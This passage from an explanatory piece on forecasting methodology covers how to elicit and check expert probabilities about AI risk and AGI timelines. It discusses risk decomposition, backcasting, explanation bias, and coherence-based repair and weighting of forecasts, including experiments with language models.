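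How much splitting helps depends on whether the errors at each step are related. Suppose an expert's answer at each of six steps is typically off by a factor of 1.2, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. If the errors are unrelated, many of them cancel, and the product is typically off by a factor of about 1.6. If all six answers are too low by that factor, the product is too low by a factor of about 3. An expert whose direct estimate is typically off by a factor of 3 therefore gains a lot from splitting in the first case and nothing in the second. Even small errors at each step can remove the benefit if they lean the same way, as they will if the multiple-stage objection is right.

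The errors should be smallest where an expert has evidence about a single step. For the fourth of Carlsmith's steps, the expert could look at how developers have dealt with smaller failures. There is no comparable evidence for the fifth, so estimating its probability is hardly easier than estimating the total.

### Models with many small parameters

Current AI risk models split a risk into far more than six steps. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed these models after a workshop with 22 experts. The subject is somewhat urgent in Europe, where the code of practice under the EU's AI Act asks developers of the most advanced AI models to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods but doesn't say which methods qualify.

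The models use methods from nuclear engineering. The 1975 US Reactor Safety Study used event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of a catastrophic accident. An event tree starts from a first failure, such as a loss of coolant, and follows what happens depending on whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts from the accident and works back to the failures that could produce it. Some branches meet at an "and", where every failure has to occur, and others at an "or", where one is enough. The "or" branches let a fault tree include the alternative routes that Carlsmith's chain leaves out. However, a fault tree is open to both biases at once, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel.

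Jackson and colleagues doubt that the method transfers directly to AI. Reactor engineers could list most of the ways a plant might fail, but a general-purpose AI system works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error.

Some newer proposals use Bayesian networks, in which each event has a probability for every combination of its causes. This accounts for linked steps, because the modeller has to state how each step depends on the others. In a cyberattack, for instance, the later stages can succeed only if the earlier ones did. The modeller can update one part of the network with results from capability tests or real incidents, and the overall risk estimate changes with it.

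A network of events requires many more questions than a chain. An event with five yes-or-no causes needs 2⁵, or 32, probabilities, one for each combination of causes. If each of six events could depend on all the earlier ones, the whole network would need 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 63. Carlsmith's chain needs only six because it follows the single path on which everything goes wrong. Some of the other 57 probabilities would be zero by definition, but the rest describe routes the chain leaves out, such as a disaster without strong incentives. Modellers can ask fewer questions by removing links between events, but each time they do, they assume that the two events don't affect each other directly. Some simpler models of cybersecurity risk treat their variables as independent or nearly so, and therefore again neglect the dependence between them.

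Jackson and colleagues also note that it is hard to get well-calibrated parameters from experts, and asking for more parameters makes the answers more hurried. One framework they describe avoids some of these problems by asking assessors to state their assumptions and give broad bands of risk instead of exact probabilities.

A detailed model is therefore most likely to beat a direct estimate when many of its parts have data of their own. Some parts of a cyberattack model have such data, because testers can measure how often an AI system completes a given stage. A model of human disempowerment has very few such parts, and if experts have to guess nearly all the values, the detail can make the total look better founded than it is. The modeller can add one question that asks the same experts for the total before they see the model. If they say 5% and the model then gives 0.2%, the modeller can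 go back through the steps with them to look for the missing route or the overcautious answer.

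## Working backwards from an assumed outcome

Backcasting reverses the order of a chain of steps, which works forward from today. The expert assumes that AI outperforms people at nearly all work by some date, then works out what must have happened first. This can reveal a required step that the expert had overlooked. But it also requires treating the outcome as real for a while, and people who do that tend to think it more likely afterwards.

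### From energy policy to forecasting

Backcasting comes from energy planning. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, some analysts asked experts to describe a desirable energy future and then studied how feasible it was, as Wilson, Tansey and Leroy recount in *Integrated Backcasting*. John Robinson named the method. In *Energy backcasting* (1982), he proposed setting policy goals first and then working out how to meet them. In *Futures under glass: A recipe for people who hate to predict* (1990), he applied the method to environment and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead.

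This kind of backcasting isn't meant to produce probabilities. Planners start from a future they want, and finding a workable way to halve a country's oil use doesn't show that the country will do it. Policy researchers have since applied the method to AI. A workshop in Washington in June 2024 combined backcasting with lessons from history to help governments prepare for advances in AI (RAND, 2025).

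A forecaster can also use the method to check a probability. The assumed outcome then doesn't have to be desirable, and could be a catastrophe.

### The procedure

The forecasting version has five steps.

1. The elicitor words the outcome as precisely as for any other forecast, with a horizon, and asks the expert to assume that it has happened.
2. The expert writes a short history of how it happened, starting with the last event and asking each time what had to be in place just before.
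3. The expert picks out the events that the outcome required and ignores details that only make the story vivid, such as which company came first.
4. For each required event, the expert gives the latest date at which it could have happened and still left time for the rest.
5. The expert drops the assumption and estimates, from today's standpoint, the probability of each required event by its date. Only then does the expert estimate the probability of the outcome.

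Asking for a direct estimate before the first step is also worthwhile, because without one nobody can tell whether the exercise changed anything. But some experts will then stay close to their first number.

### An estimate that can't stand

Suppose an expert says there is a 30% chance that a company will be selling the system by the end of 2035. The expert then works back from the sale and lists three events that must happen first.

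| Required event | Latest date | Chance by that date |
|---|---|---|
| AI can complete month-long projects without help | End of 2032 | 85% |
| Developers have enough electricity to run the system at a price customers will pay | End of 2034 | 20% |
| The system outperforms professionals in tests for every mainly non-physical occupation | Mid-2035 | 45% |

By the conjunction rule, a sale that requires the electricity can't be more likely than the electricity, so a probability of 30% for the sale is inconsistent with 20% for the electricity.

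The 20% is an upper limit and not a new estimate, because the electricity alone doesn't guarantee a sale. If the expert gives the sale a 60% chance once the electricity is available, the chance of both is 12% (60% of 20%).

The expert could lower the 30%, raise the 20%, or decide that the sale doesn't require the electricity after all. Before making the last choice, the expert should see that keeping the 30% requires the other 18 percentage points to come from cases in which the electricity never arrives. Those cases have a total probability of 80%, so the sale would need a 22.5% chance (18 ÷ 80) even without the electricity. An expert who believes the sale is that likely without the electricity was wrong to call the electricity a requirement.

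The dates need as much care as the probabilities. When people write a history, they naturally give each event the date that makes the best story, but the conjunction rule requires the latest date that would still allow the outcome. If the electricity could arrive as late as mid-2035 without delaying the sale, and the expert gives a 35% chance that it arrives by then, there is no contradiction.

An expert may also still have the assumed history in mind when giving probabilities. The electricity certainly arrived in that history, so the expert may give its arrival a 60% chance for that reason, and the answer would still pass the check. The elicitor should therefore say clearly that the assumption no longer holds before asking for any probabilities.

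### Imagining that it has already happened

Prospective hindsight means imagining that a future event has already happened and then explaining it. Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington studied it in a 1989 paper on how people explain events. According to a popular account of their work, quoted in Collins's *The premortem*, prospective hindsight improves people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes" by 30%.

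The 30% figure has helped popularize the technique, but it is weak support for backcasting. To mark a reason as correct, someone has to know what caused the outcome, which is impossible for an event that hasn't happened. Even if people find 30% more of the correct reasons, their probabilities may not improve. An expert who lists thirteen ways for AI to transform the economy instead of ten might put too much weight on the longer list.

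The best-known use of prospective hindsight is the pre-mortem, which the psychologist Gary Klein proposed for organisations about to commit to a plan. As Sookocheff describes it in *The Premortem*, people who know the plan imagine that a year has passed and the plan has ended in disaster, then spend five to ten minutes writing a brief history of what went wrong.

Klein, Beth Veinott and Sterling Wiggins tested this in 2010. As Collins describes it, 178 university students assessed a lockdown plan for an H1N1 flu outbreak, each using one of five methods. The pre-mortem lowered their confidence in the plan about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing only cons. The students then thought of solutions to the problems they had found, and confidence recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

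Lower confidence is useful if people were too confident, as planners often are. The experiment can't show that these students were overconfident, because nobody carried out the plan. For a long-range risk, it is even less clear whether a higher or lower estimate would be more accurate. An expert who writes an imagined history of an AI catastrophe will probably raise their estimate of its probability, just as the students became more worried about the plan, but nobody knows whether the first estimate was too low.

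An expert might give one probability of catastrophe just after writing an imagined history of it, and a lower one ten minutes later, after considering how governments and companies could have prevented it. Everyone on a panel should therefore give their estimates at the same point in the exercise.

### Why an explained outcome seems more likely

Psychologists call the rise in probability the explanation bias. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, trace it to a 1977 experiment in which people read detailed case histories of psychiatric patients. The researchers asked some of them to explain why a patient might later have done a specific thing, such as committing suicide or contributing to the Peace Corps, the US volunteer programme. The readers knew the event was hypothetical, but those who had explained it thought it more likely than those who hadn't. Later experiments found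 the same bias with elections, sports results and people's own performance at solving anagrams.

Imagining an outcome may be enough to make it seem more likely, even without writing an explanation. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought Carter more likely to win than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Some students also had to explain the victory, but their predictions were no different from those of students who only imagined it.

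In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined either a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, a prestigious match held after the season, but they didn't predict a better season record. The two forecasts don't strictly contradict each other, but they should have moved together because invitations depend largely on the record. Similarly, if an expert raises the probability of human-level AI after writing an imagined history of how it came about, the elicitor can ask whether their forecasts for investment, electricity use and unemployment should change as well.

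Carroll's explanation was that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can picture it. Koehler (1991), in *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, reviewed the experiments and proposed instead that when people explain an outcome, they temporarily assume it is true and ask how well it fits the evidence. That changes which evidence they look for and how they interpret it, and they neglect the alternatives. On this view, any task that makes people treat a claim as true will raise their confidence in it, and the first step of backcasting is such a task.

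The laws of probability show what such a person leaves out. Suppose an expert starts at 30% for the sale by 2035, then considers how quickly AI has improved on tests of office work. In a world where the sale happens by 2035, the expert would expect to see such progress with a probability of 90%. The history therefore fits the evidence very well. But if the expert would also expect such progress with a probability of 80% in a world where the sale doesn't happen by then, the updated probability is

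(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 32.5%

The progress should raise the estimate by only 2.5 percentage points. An expert who has written just one history has considered the 90% but not the 80%, and may raise the estimate by much more.

Some increases are justified. An expert who discovers a realistic route to the outcome that they had never considered should raise the estimate. The elicitor can ask which events in the history were new to the expert. If none were, the expert has little reason to raise the estimate.

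Waiting a few days before asking for the estimate may not remove the bias. Hirt and Markman cite a 1983 experiment in which people became more confident in a theory after explaining why it might be true, and remained more confident a week later.

### Backward planning gives later dates

Experiments on people's own tasks point to the opposite effect. People usually expect to finish a project sooner than they do, partly because they imagine a smooth sequence of steps from start to finish. Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016), in *Backward planning*, tested whether planning from the last step to the first would make predictions more realistic. Practitioners had recommended backward planning for years, but Wiese and colleagues knew of no earlier experiment on it.

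In four studies, participants were randomly assigned to plan backward, plan forward, or receive no instructions about direction. The table shows how long before the deadline people in each group expected to finish, on average.

| Participants and task | Backward | Forward | No instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 232 students, getting ready for an imaginary date | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
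| 136 students, an imaginary 12-page paper | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| 147 students, a real project of their own | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| 187 online participants, a real project of their own | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

In every study, the backward planners expected to finish closer to the deadline. They didn't expect to spend significantly more hours on the work itself, so they had probably allowed more time for interruptions and delays. But the evidence for that explanation is uneven, because backward planners expected more obstacles in the first two studies but not in the two with real projects, and they listed more steps only in the first study.

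The last study also compared predicted and actual finishing times. Two weeks later, 125 of the participants reported that they had finished. Those who had planned forward finished 1.9 days later than they had predicted, and those given no instruction finished 1.2 days later. The backward planners' predictions were off by 0.2 days.

Wiese and colleagues attribute the improvement to more realistic predictions, but their averages suggest that these explain only about half of it. Among the people who finished, the backward planners had predicted a finish about 0.7 days later than everyone else and actually finished about 0.75 days earlier. Neither difference is statistically significant alone, so the split is uncertain. The split matters for AI because a student can make a prediction come true by working faster, while most experts on a panel can't do much to bring human-level AI forward or delay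 it.

Later dates also improve forecasts only when people expect things too soon. Todd found that recent AI forecasts gave dates that were too late, so even later dates would have made them worse.

Planning backward can also make people more confident of success. In *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017) found that backward planners had higher expectations of reaching their goals than forward planners did, and felt less time pressure. A person can expect to finish later and be more confident of finishing without contradiction. But for a question with a horizon, expecting a later finish lowers the probability, while being more confident of finishing raises it. Suppose an expert's probability that the system will ever exist rises from 80% to 90% during the exercise, while the probability that it arrives by 2035, if it ever does, falls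 from 40% to 30%. The overall probability for 2035 then drops from 32% to 27%. With slightly different numbers, it would have risen.

### Writing the other history

The usual remedy for the explanation bias is to have people explain a different outcome as well. After describing how the system came to be on sale by 2035, the expert writes a second history in which it is still not on sale at the end of that year.

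Hirt and Markman tested what the second explanation has to be about. They gave 307 students case histories of a successful and an unsuccessful firefighter, with four of each firefighter's answers to a test of risk-taking. Two of the four answers were risky and two were cautious for both firefighters, so the answers showed no link between risk-taking and success. Some students then explained why risk-takers might make better firefighters, some why they might make worse ones, and some why there might be no link. Others explained two of these possibilities in turn, and a control group solved maths problems instead. Everyone then rated the link from 1 (strongly negative) through 7 (none) to 13 (strongly positive), and estimated the correlation.

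| What the students explained | Average rating | Average estimated correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.2 | 0.32 |
| Risk-takers do worse | 5.9 | −0.17 |
| There is no link | 8.1 | 0.29 |
| Risk-takers do better | 10.1 | 0.65 |
| Any two of these, in either order | 8.2 to 8.9 | 0.26 to 0.33 |

Explaining a single possibility moved students' estimate of the correlation from 0.32 to either 0.65 or −0.17, depending on which possibility they explained, although everyone had seen the same evidence. A second explanation removed the effect, whichever pair of possibilities a student had explained. Ratings did not differ significantly between students who explained "better" and "no link" and those who explained "worse" and "no link", so students don't seem to have simply averaged their two explanations, which would have made the first group's ratings higher. In their written reasons, students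 with two explanations were as likely to mention the possibility they hadn't been asked about as the ones they had, so the second task had apparently led them to consider the whole range.

An elicitor therefore doesn't have to ask for the exact opposite of the first history. For the sale by 2035, the second history could have the system arrive in 2045, or have AI take over most office work but never become reliable enough for the rest. The second history does have to be believable, because Hirt and Markman found in a third experiment that the remedy's effect depends on how plausible people find the alternative. A history in which an asteroid ends AI research in 2029 probably wouldn't help.

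The second history should also be short, and three good reasons for each outcome are probably safer than a dozen. Psychologists have proposed that people judge how likely an outcome is partly by how hard it is to think of reasons for it, so someone who struggles to find twelve ways for a project to fail may conclude that it will succeed.

The table shows that the second explanation only undid the harm from the first. Students who gave two explanations ended up at a correlation of around 0.3, even though the test answers they had read contained no correlation. That was about the same as the control group, which had explained nothing. (The students may have had other grounds for believing that firefighters need to take risks.) In backcasting, two histories may likewise only return an expert to the original estimate. Any gain would then have to come from the list of required events and dates,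 which the firefighter experiment didn't include.

None of these experiments tested whether experts' probabilities were more coherent with backcasting than with direct estimates. They measured confidence, predicted dates and single judgments, mostly among students. Working back from the outcome can expose a contradiction like the one between 30% and 20%, but that doesn't show that experts who work this way contradict themselves less often.

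### What would enable or block AGI

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel which factors will enable or block AGI by 2040. This comes close to backcasting because it makes experts think about what the outcome depends on. But the question covers both possibilities, and experts don't have to assume that AGI has arrived, so it should carry less risk of making AGI seem likelier than backcasting does. In that respect, it resembles a short version of the two histories.

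However, the factors can't be used in the same way as required events. An enabling factor makes AGI more likely, but AGI may not need it. If an expert names higher investment as an enabling factor and gives it a 10% chance, their probability of AGI can still be 20%, which is roughly what the panel's medians imply for 2039. If AGI required higher investment, its probability could be no more than 10%.

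Blocking factors are just as ambiguous. A shortage of electricity might make AGI by 2040 impossible or only less likely. If it makes AGI impossible, an expert who gives the shortage an 85% chance can't give AGI more than 15%. If it only makes AGI less likely, the same 85% sets no firm limit.

An elicitor could resolve this by asking one more question for each factor: "If this goes the other way, how likely is AGI by 2040?" If an expert answers zero for an enabling factor, they consider it a requirement, so their probability for AGI can't exceed their probability for that factor. An expert who answers 15% has given a conditional forecast, which the elicitor can check with the rule of total probability. Both checks have to use one person's answers, not the panel's medians.

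## Finding and repairing inconsistent answers

A sensible procedure for handling contradictions in an expert's answers starts before the survey, when the elicitor adds some overlapping questions to reveal them. The elicitor then flags any contradictions, shows them to the expert and allows a revision, because the expert may know which number was a mistake. The elicitor excludes, repairs or down-weights answers only if they are still inconsistent after this step.

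### Planning the overlap

Olson and Karvetski (2013), in *Improving expert judgment by coherence weighting*, measured consistency with only two extra judgments for each probability of interest. For example, a survey that asks for the chance that the system exists by 2050 could also ask how likely mass unemployment is if the system exists by then, and how likely it is that both happen. By the product rule, the third answer should equal the first multiplied by the second.

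An expert with no idea might answer 50% to every question, and some overlaps between questions would not reveal this. Those answers satisfy the complement rule and the rules for later horizons, conjunctions and total probability. They break the product rule, because half of 50% is 25%, not 50%. They also break the rule for separate parts, because two parts of 50% add up to 100%, not the 50% given for the whole. An elicitor with room for only one check should use one of these last two rules.

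### Seven flags in the economic survey

Karger and colleagues followed most of this procedure in their survey on AI and the economy. They looked for seven kinds of suspicious answer, using only each person's median forecasts, both overall and under the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios.

| Flag | What triggers it | Certain contradiction? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Implied forecast | The overall forecast differs from the probability-weighted average of the scenario forecasts by more than five times the overall forecast | No |
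| 2. Outside the range | The overall forecast is below the lowest scenario forecast or above the highest | Yes |
| 3. Scenario order | The forecasts neither rise nor fall steadily from slow to moderate to rapid | No |
| 4. Unusual direction | AI progress pushes the outcome the opposite way from what over 85% of participants expect | No |
| 5. Change of direction | AI progress pushes the outcome one way in 2030 and the other way in 2050 | No |
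| 6. Surprising size | The forecast is outside broad limits, such as −2% to 30% for yearly growth | No |
| 7. Jobs total | In one scenario, unemployment and the shares of white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs add up to over 100% | No |

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that many reasonable forecasts could trigger a flag. They wanted to make sure that unusual answers were intentional and not typing errors. For example, an economist might trigger the third flag by predicting that moderate progress would draw people into work and rapid progress would push them out. The fourth flag compares people with one another, so it can catch someone who disagrees with the others but whose own answers are consistent. The sixth catches anyone who expects unemployment above 30%, as some people who take rapid progress seriously might.

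Even the seventh flag isn't strict, because medians need not add up to 100%. Suppose an expert sees three equally likely futures. In each, two of the three job types employ 45% of workers each and the third employs 10%, but the smallest type is different in each future. The median for every type is 45%, so the three medians add up to 135%.

The first flag has the same difficulty. For forecaster A, who gave rapid progress a 40% chance, the weighted average of 8% and 2% growth was 4.4%. But A's overall median is only 2.6%, because the slower case has more than half of the probability and its growth rates are all close to 2%. An answer of 2.5% would therefore be nearly right as A's overall median, but would contradict A's other answers if it were meant as an overall average.

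Some tolerance is therefore necessary, but a factor of five allows almost anything. Someone who forecasts 2.5% growth overall triggers the flag only if their scenario forecasts average more than 15% or less than −10%. For labour force participation, an overall forecast of 61% would require scenario forecasts averaging more than 366%, so no one can trigger the flag.

### Why the overall median must lie within the range

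The second flag needs no tolerance. Suppose an expert's median growth forecasts are 2% for slow progress, 2.5% for moderate and 3.5% for rapid. In each scenario, growth has at least a 50% chance of being 3.5% or lower. If the three scenarios cover every possibility, as Karger and colleagues intended, the overall chance is a weighted average of these three chances, so it is also at least 50%, whatever probabilities the expert gives the scenarios. The overall median therefore can't be above 3.5% or, by the same argument, below 2%. An expert who gives 4% overall has made a mistake somewhere.

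The check still misses many inconsistent answers. An expert who gives slow progress a 95% chance could write 3.4% overall and pass. With so much probability on one scenario, the overall median has to lie between the 47th and 53rd percentiles of the expert's forecast for that scenario, so it would probably be close to 2%. Karger and colleagues could not run this stricter test for slow progress because they had no ranges for that scenario.

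### Inviting revisions, then excluding

The researchers emailed every economist, AI expert and superforecaster who had a flagged answer. They described the check, listed the flagged answers and invited revisions, but added that nobody had to change an answer that reflected their beliefs. People who reported spending a lot of time on this received an extra $50. The researchers did not contact the members of the public, who had made several of the same mistakes.

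Only the second flag led to exclusion. If someone triggered it and didn't revise, the researchers dropped all of that person's forecasts for that outcome and year but kept their other forecasts. The table shows the growth forecasts for 2030 before and after both steps, and the number of people behind each plotted result.

| | People, before | People, after | Overall, before | Overall, after | If rapid, before | If rapid, after |
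|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 69 | 64 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| AI experts | 52 | 47 | 2.6% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters | 38 | 35 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.9% | 3.7% |
| Public | 401 | 261 | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.8% | 3.5% |

The number of people dropped from the plots overstates how many contradicted themselves, because the plots also leave out anyone with a missing answer for either year. For 2030 alone, 66 economists and 295 members of the public had usable growth forecasts under rapid progress. Losses among the public were also larger because they had no chance to correct their answers. For labour force participation, the plotted samples were even smaller, with 60 economists and 226 members of the public.

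Karger and colleagues call the changes in the results small, and they are small compared with the economists' uncertainty. But the economists' forecast under rapid progress went from 1.0 to 0.8 percentage points above their overall forecast, so the apparent effect of rapid progress shrank by a fifth. Weighting the economists by experience and region moved the same forecast by the same amount.

All four groups' forecasts for rapid progress fell. Revisions can't explain the fall in the public's forecasts, so the people excluded from that sample must have tended to give higher forecasts. Some had probably made typing errors, but if people who expect fast growth are more careless with the overall question, excluding them biases the result downward. Publishing a third set of figures, calculated after revision but before exclusion, would show how much each step contributed.

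### Asking related questions together or apart

An elicitor can put related questions together, where experts will notice the links, or scatter them through the survey. Andrews and Sarkar compared the two arrangements using language models, which can answer each question in a separate session without seeing the other answers.

The researchers gave 15 models a stock's last 60 daily returns and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall within a certain range. Four basic ranges can be combined into 14 events, and they asked about all 14 for each of 100 combinations of stock and date. The models' average incoherence scores ranged from 0.002 to 0.199. The researchers then varied the procedure, but only for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI that had the lowest score.

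| Change to the procedure | Effect on incoherence |
|---|---|
| All 14 questions in one session | Fell almost to zero |
| Each question paired with its complement | Fell |
| Questions paired without such a close link | Rose |
| Average of up to five answers to each question | Fell slightly |
| Past frequency of each range supplied | Fell |
| A forecasting procedure prescribed | Rose a lot |
| Company name and a news headline added | Rose a lot |
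| An irrelevant remark added | Usually rose, up to about tenfold |

Averaging helped little because the model gave the same answer to 95% of the questions in all five sessions, so most of its contradictions recurred each time. People's answers vary more when a question is repeated, so averaging might help them more if the elicitor can keep them from remembering their first answer.

In one irrelevant remark, the user mentioned that their phone battery was at 70%. In another, the user said they knew little about forecasting but had a gut feeling of about 70%. The gut-feeling remark and a remark that the user felt optimistic had two of the largest effects. Experts might be harder to distract, but survey designers still have reason to keep irrelevant numbers out of the background material.

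Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single day two, five or ten years ahead. The incoherence score rose to between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the score for next-day returns. The long-range question was also longer and required the model to assume that the company's shares would still be trading, so distance in time may not be the cause.

A model given all 14 questions at once can estimate the four basic ranges and get the other answers by addition. The answers would then be coherent even if the four estimates were poor. The experiment measured coherence, not accuracy, so it doesn't show that the forecasts improved.

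An experiment with people suggests this concern is justified. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) asked 58 psychology students to rate four linked statements on each of 60 topics. For the first moon landing, the statements were that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he wasn't, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one of the two was. Twenty-eight students rated each topic's four statements in a row. The other 30 rated one statement from every topic before returning to any topic.

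Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023), in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, reanalysed the answers and found that consistency was a better sign of knowledge when the statements were far apart. A student who sees all four statements together can make the probabilities add up without knowing who landed first. With some sixty questions in between, the student would need an excellent memory to do this. A student who knows the answer will be consistent without trying, giving 100% for Armstrong, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for either.

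An elicitor can get the benefits of both arrangements by asking the questions apart and later showing the expert the linked answers together. The first step shows whether the expert's beliefs are consistent without prompting, and the second produces a usable set of probabilities. If there is time for only one arrangement, asking the questions together is better for producing usable forecasts, and asking them apart is better for judging the experts.

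### Repairing a whole panel

Some experts still contradict themselves after being invited to revise their answers, and averages can be inconsistent even when every expert is consistent, if some of them skip questions. Osherson and Vardi's coherent approximation principle handles both problems. It pools every answer from every expert and finds the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest sum of squared differences from those answers. If every expert is consistent and answers every question, the result is the plain average.

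Alice, Bob and Chris each skipped a question, and the judges' average answers were 67.5% for event p, 10% for q and 20% for both events happening. These averages are inconsistent because p and q can't both happen more often than q does. The repair leaves p alone and moves the other two figures to 15%, halfway between them, because two judges answered each question. If ten judges had answered the question about q, with the same average, both figures would end up at 11.7%, because the repair gives more weight to an average based on more answers.

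The calculation quickly gets harder because the number of possible outcomes doubles with each basic event, reaching over a billion for thirty events. Predd and colleagues avoid this by repairing small groups of linked answers, such as a conjunction and its two parts, one group at a time, and then repeating the process. They proved that no round can worsen the total Brier score, whichever events occur. For a panel with 1,598 forecasts, the method took about ten seconds on a mid-2000s computer, while an earlier method took hours. The repaired answers can still contain contradictions that involve more answers than any one group contains, such as the three rival companies with a 40% chance each.

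Predd and colleagues tested the method on five panels whose forecasts had already resolved. Each person had judged 34 events, 24 of them combinations such as "p and q" or "p or not q". The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Panel and subject | Original answers | Each person repaired | Plain average of the panel | Whole panel repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 47 business students, share prices | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
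| 31 students, economic indicators | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| 29 basketball fans, one game | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| 36 basketball fans, another game | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| 17 homeowners, house prices and pollution | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

Repairing each person's answers separately reduced their error by 9% to 19%. The theorem on coherence and scoring guarantees an improvement, but not one this large. Repairing the whole panel's answers together gave errors 3% to 14% lower than plain averaging. Most of the questions were about combinations of events, which people find hard, so repair would probably help less in a survey with fewer linked questions.

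The scores also show that repair does little for people who don't know much. Answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The business students and the homeowners scored worse than that both before and after each person's answers were repaired.

For small probabilities, the result depends heavily on how the analyst measures change. Suppose one expert gives an AI catastrophe a 1% chance and another gives it 20%. Minimizing the squared change moves both to the average, 10.5%. Hess and Levine describe a measure based on the logarithmic score that instead gives the geometric mean of the odds, equivalent to a probability of 4.8%. They also show that reversing the roles of the old and new probabilities in that measure gives 10.5% again. An analyst should therefore choose the measure before seeing the results and also report the result under the other measure.

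### Giving consistent experts more weight

The coherent approximation counts every answer equally. Coherence weighting gives more influence to experts whose answers needed less repair. One common formula is

weight = e^(−β × d)

where d is the square root of the sum of squared changes that the repair made to an expert's answers, and β sets how severely the formula punishes inconsistency. The expert who said 30%, 35% and 50% needed three changes of 5 points, so d is 0.087. A fully consistent expert has a d of zero and a weight of 1.

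Suppose the consistent expert gives the system a 20% chance by 2050, and the inconsistent expert's repaired figure is 55%. With equal weights, their average is 37.5%. If β is 10, the inconsistent expert has a weight of 0.42 and the average falls to 30%. If β is 100, that expert has almost no weight and the average is 20%. A 15-point addition error can therefore nearly eliminate an expert's influence on the average, although it may be very weak evidence of how much they know about AI.

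Collins and colleagues tried several formulas and values of β on simulated panels drawn from the students in the moon-landing experiment. In the best case, weighting reduced the average absolute error by 21.4% compared with equal weights. This gain was in addition to any from repair, which they had already applied to everyone's answers. Panels of more than about ten people gained little from each extra member.

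The 21.4% gain may be overstated because it is the best result from many combinations tested on the same data. It was also measured by absolute error, which isn't a proper score and rewards exaggerated certainty. Strong weighting tended to pick out students who were both consistent and certain, so some of the gain may come from the choice of score. That choice can't explain the whole benefit, because Karvetski and colleagues originally found that weighting also helped under the Brier score, which is proper.

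Collins and colleagues found a larger gain, up to 38.0%, in experiments where 2,858 people worked out probabilities about two imaginary species of turtle. Participants had all the figures they needed to calculate the right answers using the rules of probability. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, used a similar task with 50 British intelligence analysts, who judged which of four tribes a detained man came from, given the size of each tribe and 12 clues. Repairing the analysts' answers also made them more accurate. Tasks like these mostly test consistency, whereas a forecaster of human-level AI has no set of figures from which to calculate the answer.

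Election forecasts are a closer comparison. Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, used nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 people made for the 2008 US presidential election. Weighting people by their likely credibility when repairing inconsistent estimates gave significantly more accurate results than weighting everyone equally.

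Coherence weighting gives too much weight to people who answer 50% to everything. Four participants in the turtle experiments did so, and their answers were perfectly consistent but wrong by about 25 points on average. In one version of the task, panels of 100 did slightly worse than panels of 25 under the most severe weighting, because a larger panel was more likely to include one of the four. Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left the complement rule out of their measure of consistency, because answers of 50% always satisfy that rule. An elicitor can also let experts skip questions they know nothing about, so that they don't have to write 50%.

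### Do consistent people forecast better?

Early studies by George Wright and colleagues found no reliable link between people's consistency and their accuracy. Collins and colleagues think those studies were too small and used a measure of consistency that let opposite errors cancel. Later studies did find a link, for example in forecasts of the 2011 baseball champion. Superforecasters also do better than other forecasters on tests of logical consistency. But they differ in many other ways, including effort and general ability, so this doesn't show that consistency made them accurate.

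The link is also weaker across topics than within one. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student's answer on one topic by the student's consistency on the other 59, the gain nearly disappeared, especially for students who had seen related statements together. So an economist's consistent employment forecasts don't show that the economist has any special insight into extinction.

Evidence from AI models supports the same conclusion, with similar doubts. Andrews and Sarkar found a rank correlation of 0.91 between incoherence and Brier score across their 15 models, so the more coherent models were usually more accurate. But the models differed little in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Paleka and colleagues compared accuracy with each kind of consistency separately, using models from 2024 and questions that had since resolved. A correlation of 1 in the table would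 mean that inconsistency and forecasting error rise together perfectly.

| Rule | Questions from forecasting websites | Questions written from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Product, with three events | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conjunction | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Complement | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Same question in other words | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| One event implies another | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 |
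| All ten rules together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The product rule was the best guide on the website questions and nearly the best on the others. This fits the fact that a respondent can't satisfy it by answering 50% every time. Some of the low correlations are less reliable. The correlation for total probability on the website questions rises from 0.20 to 0.77 with a second measure of inconsistency, while the one for the product rule hardly changes.

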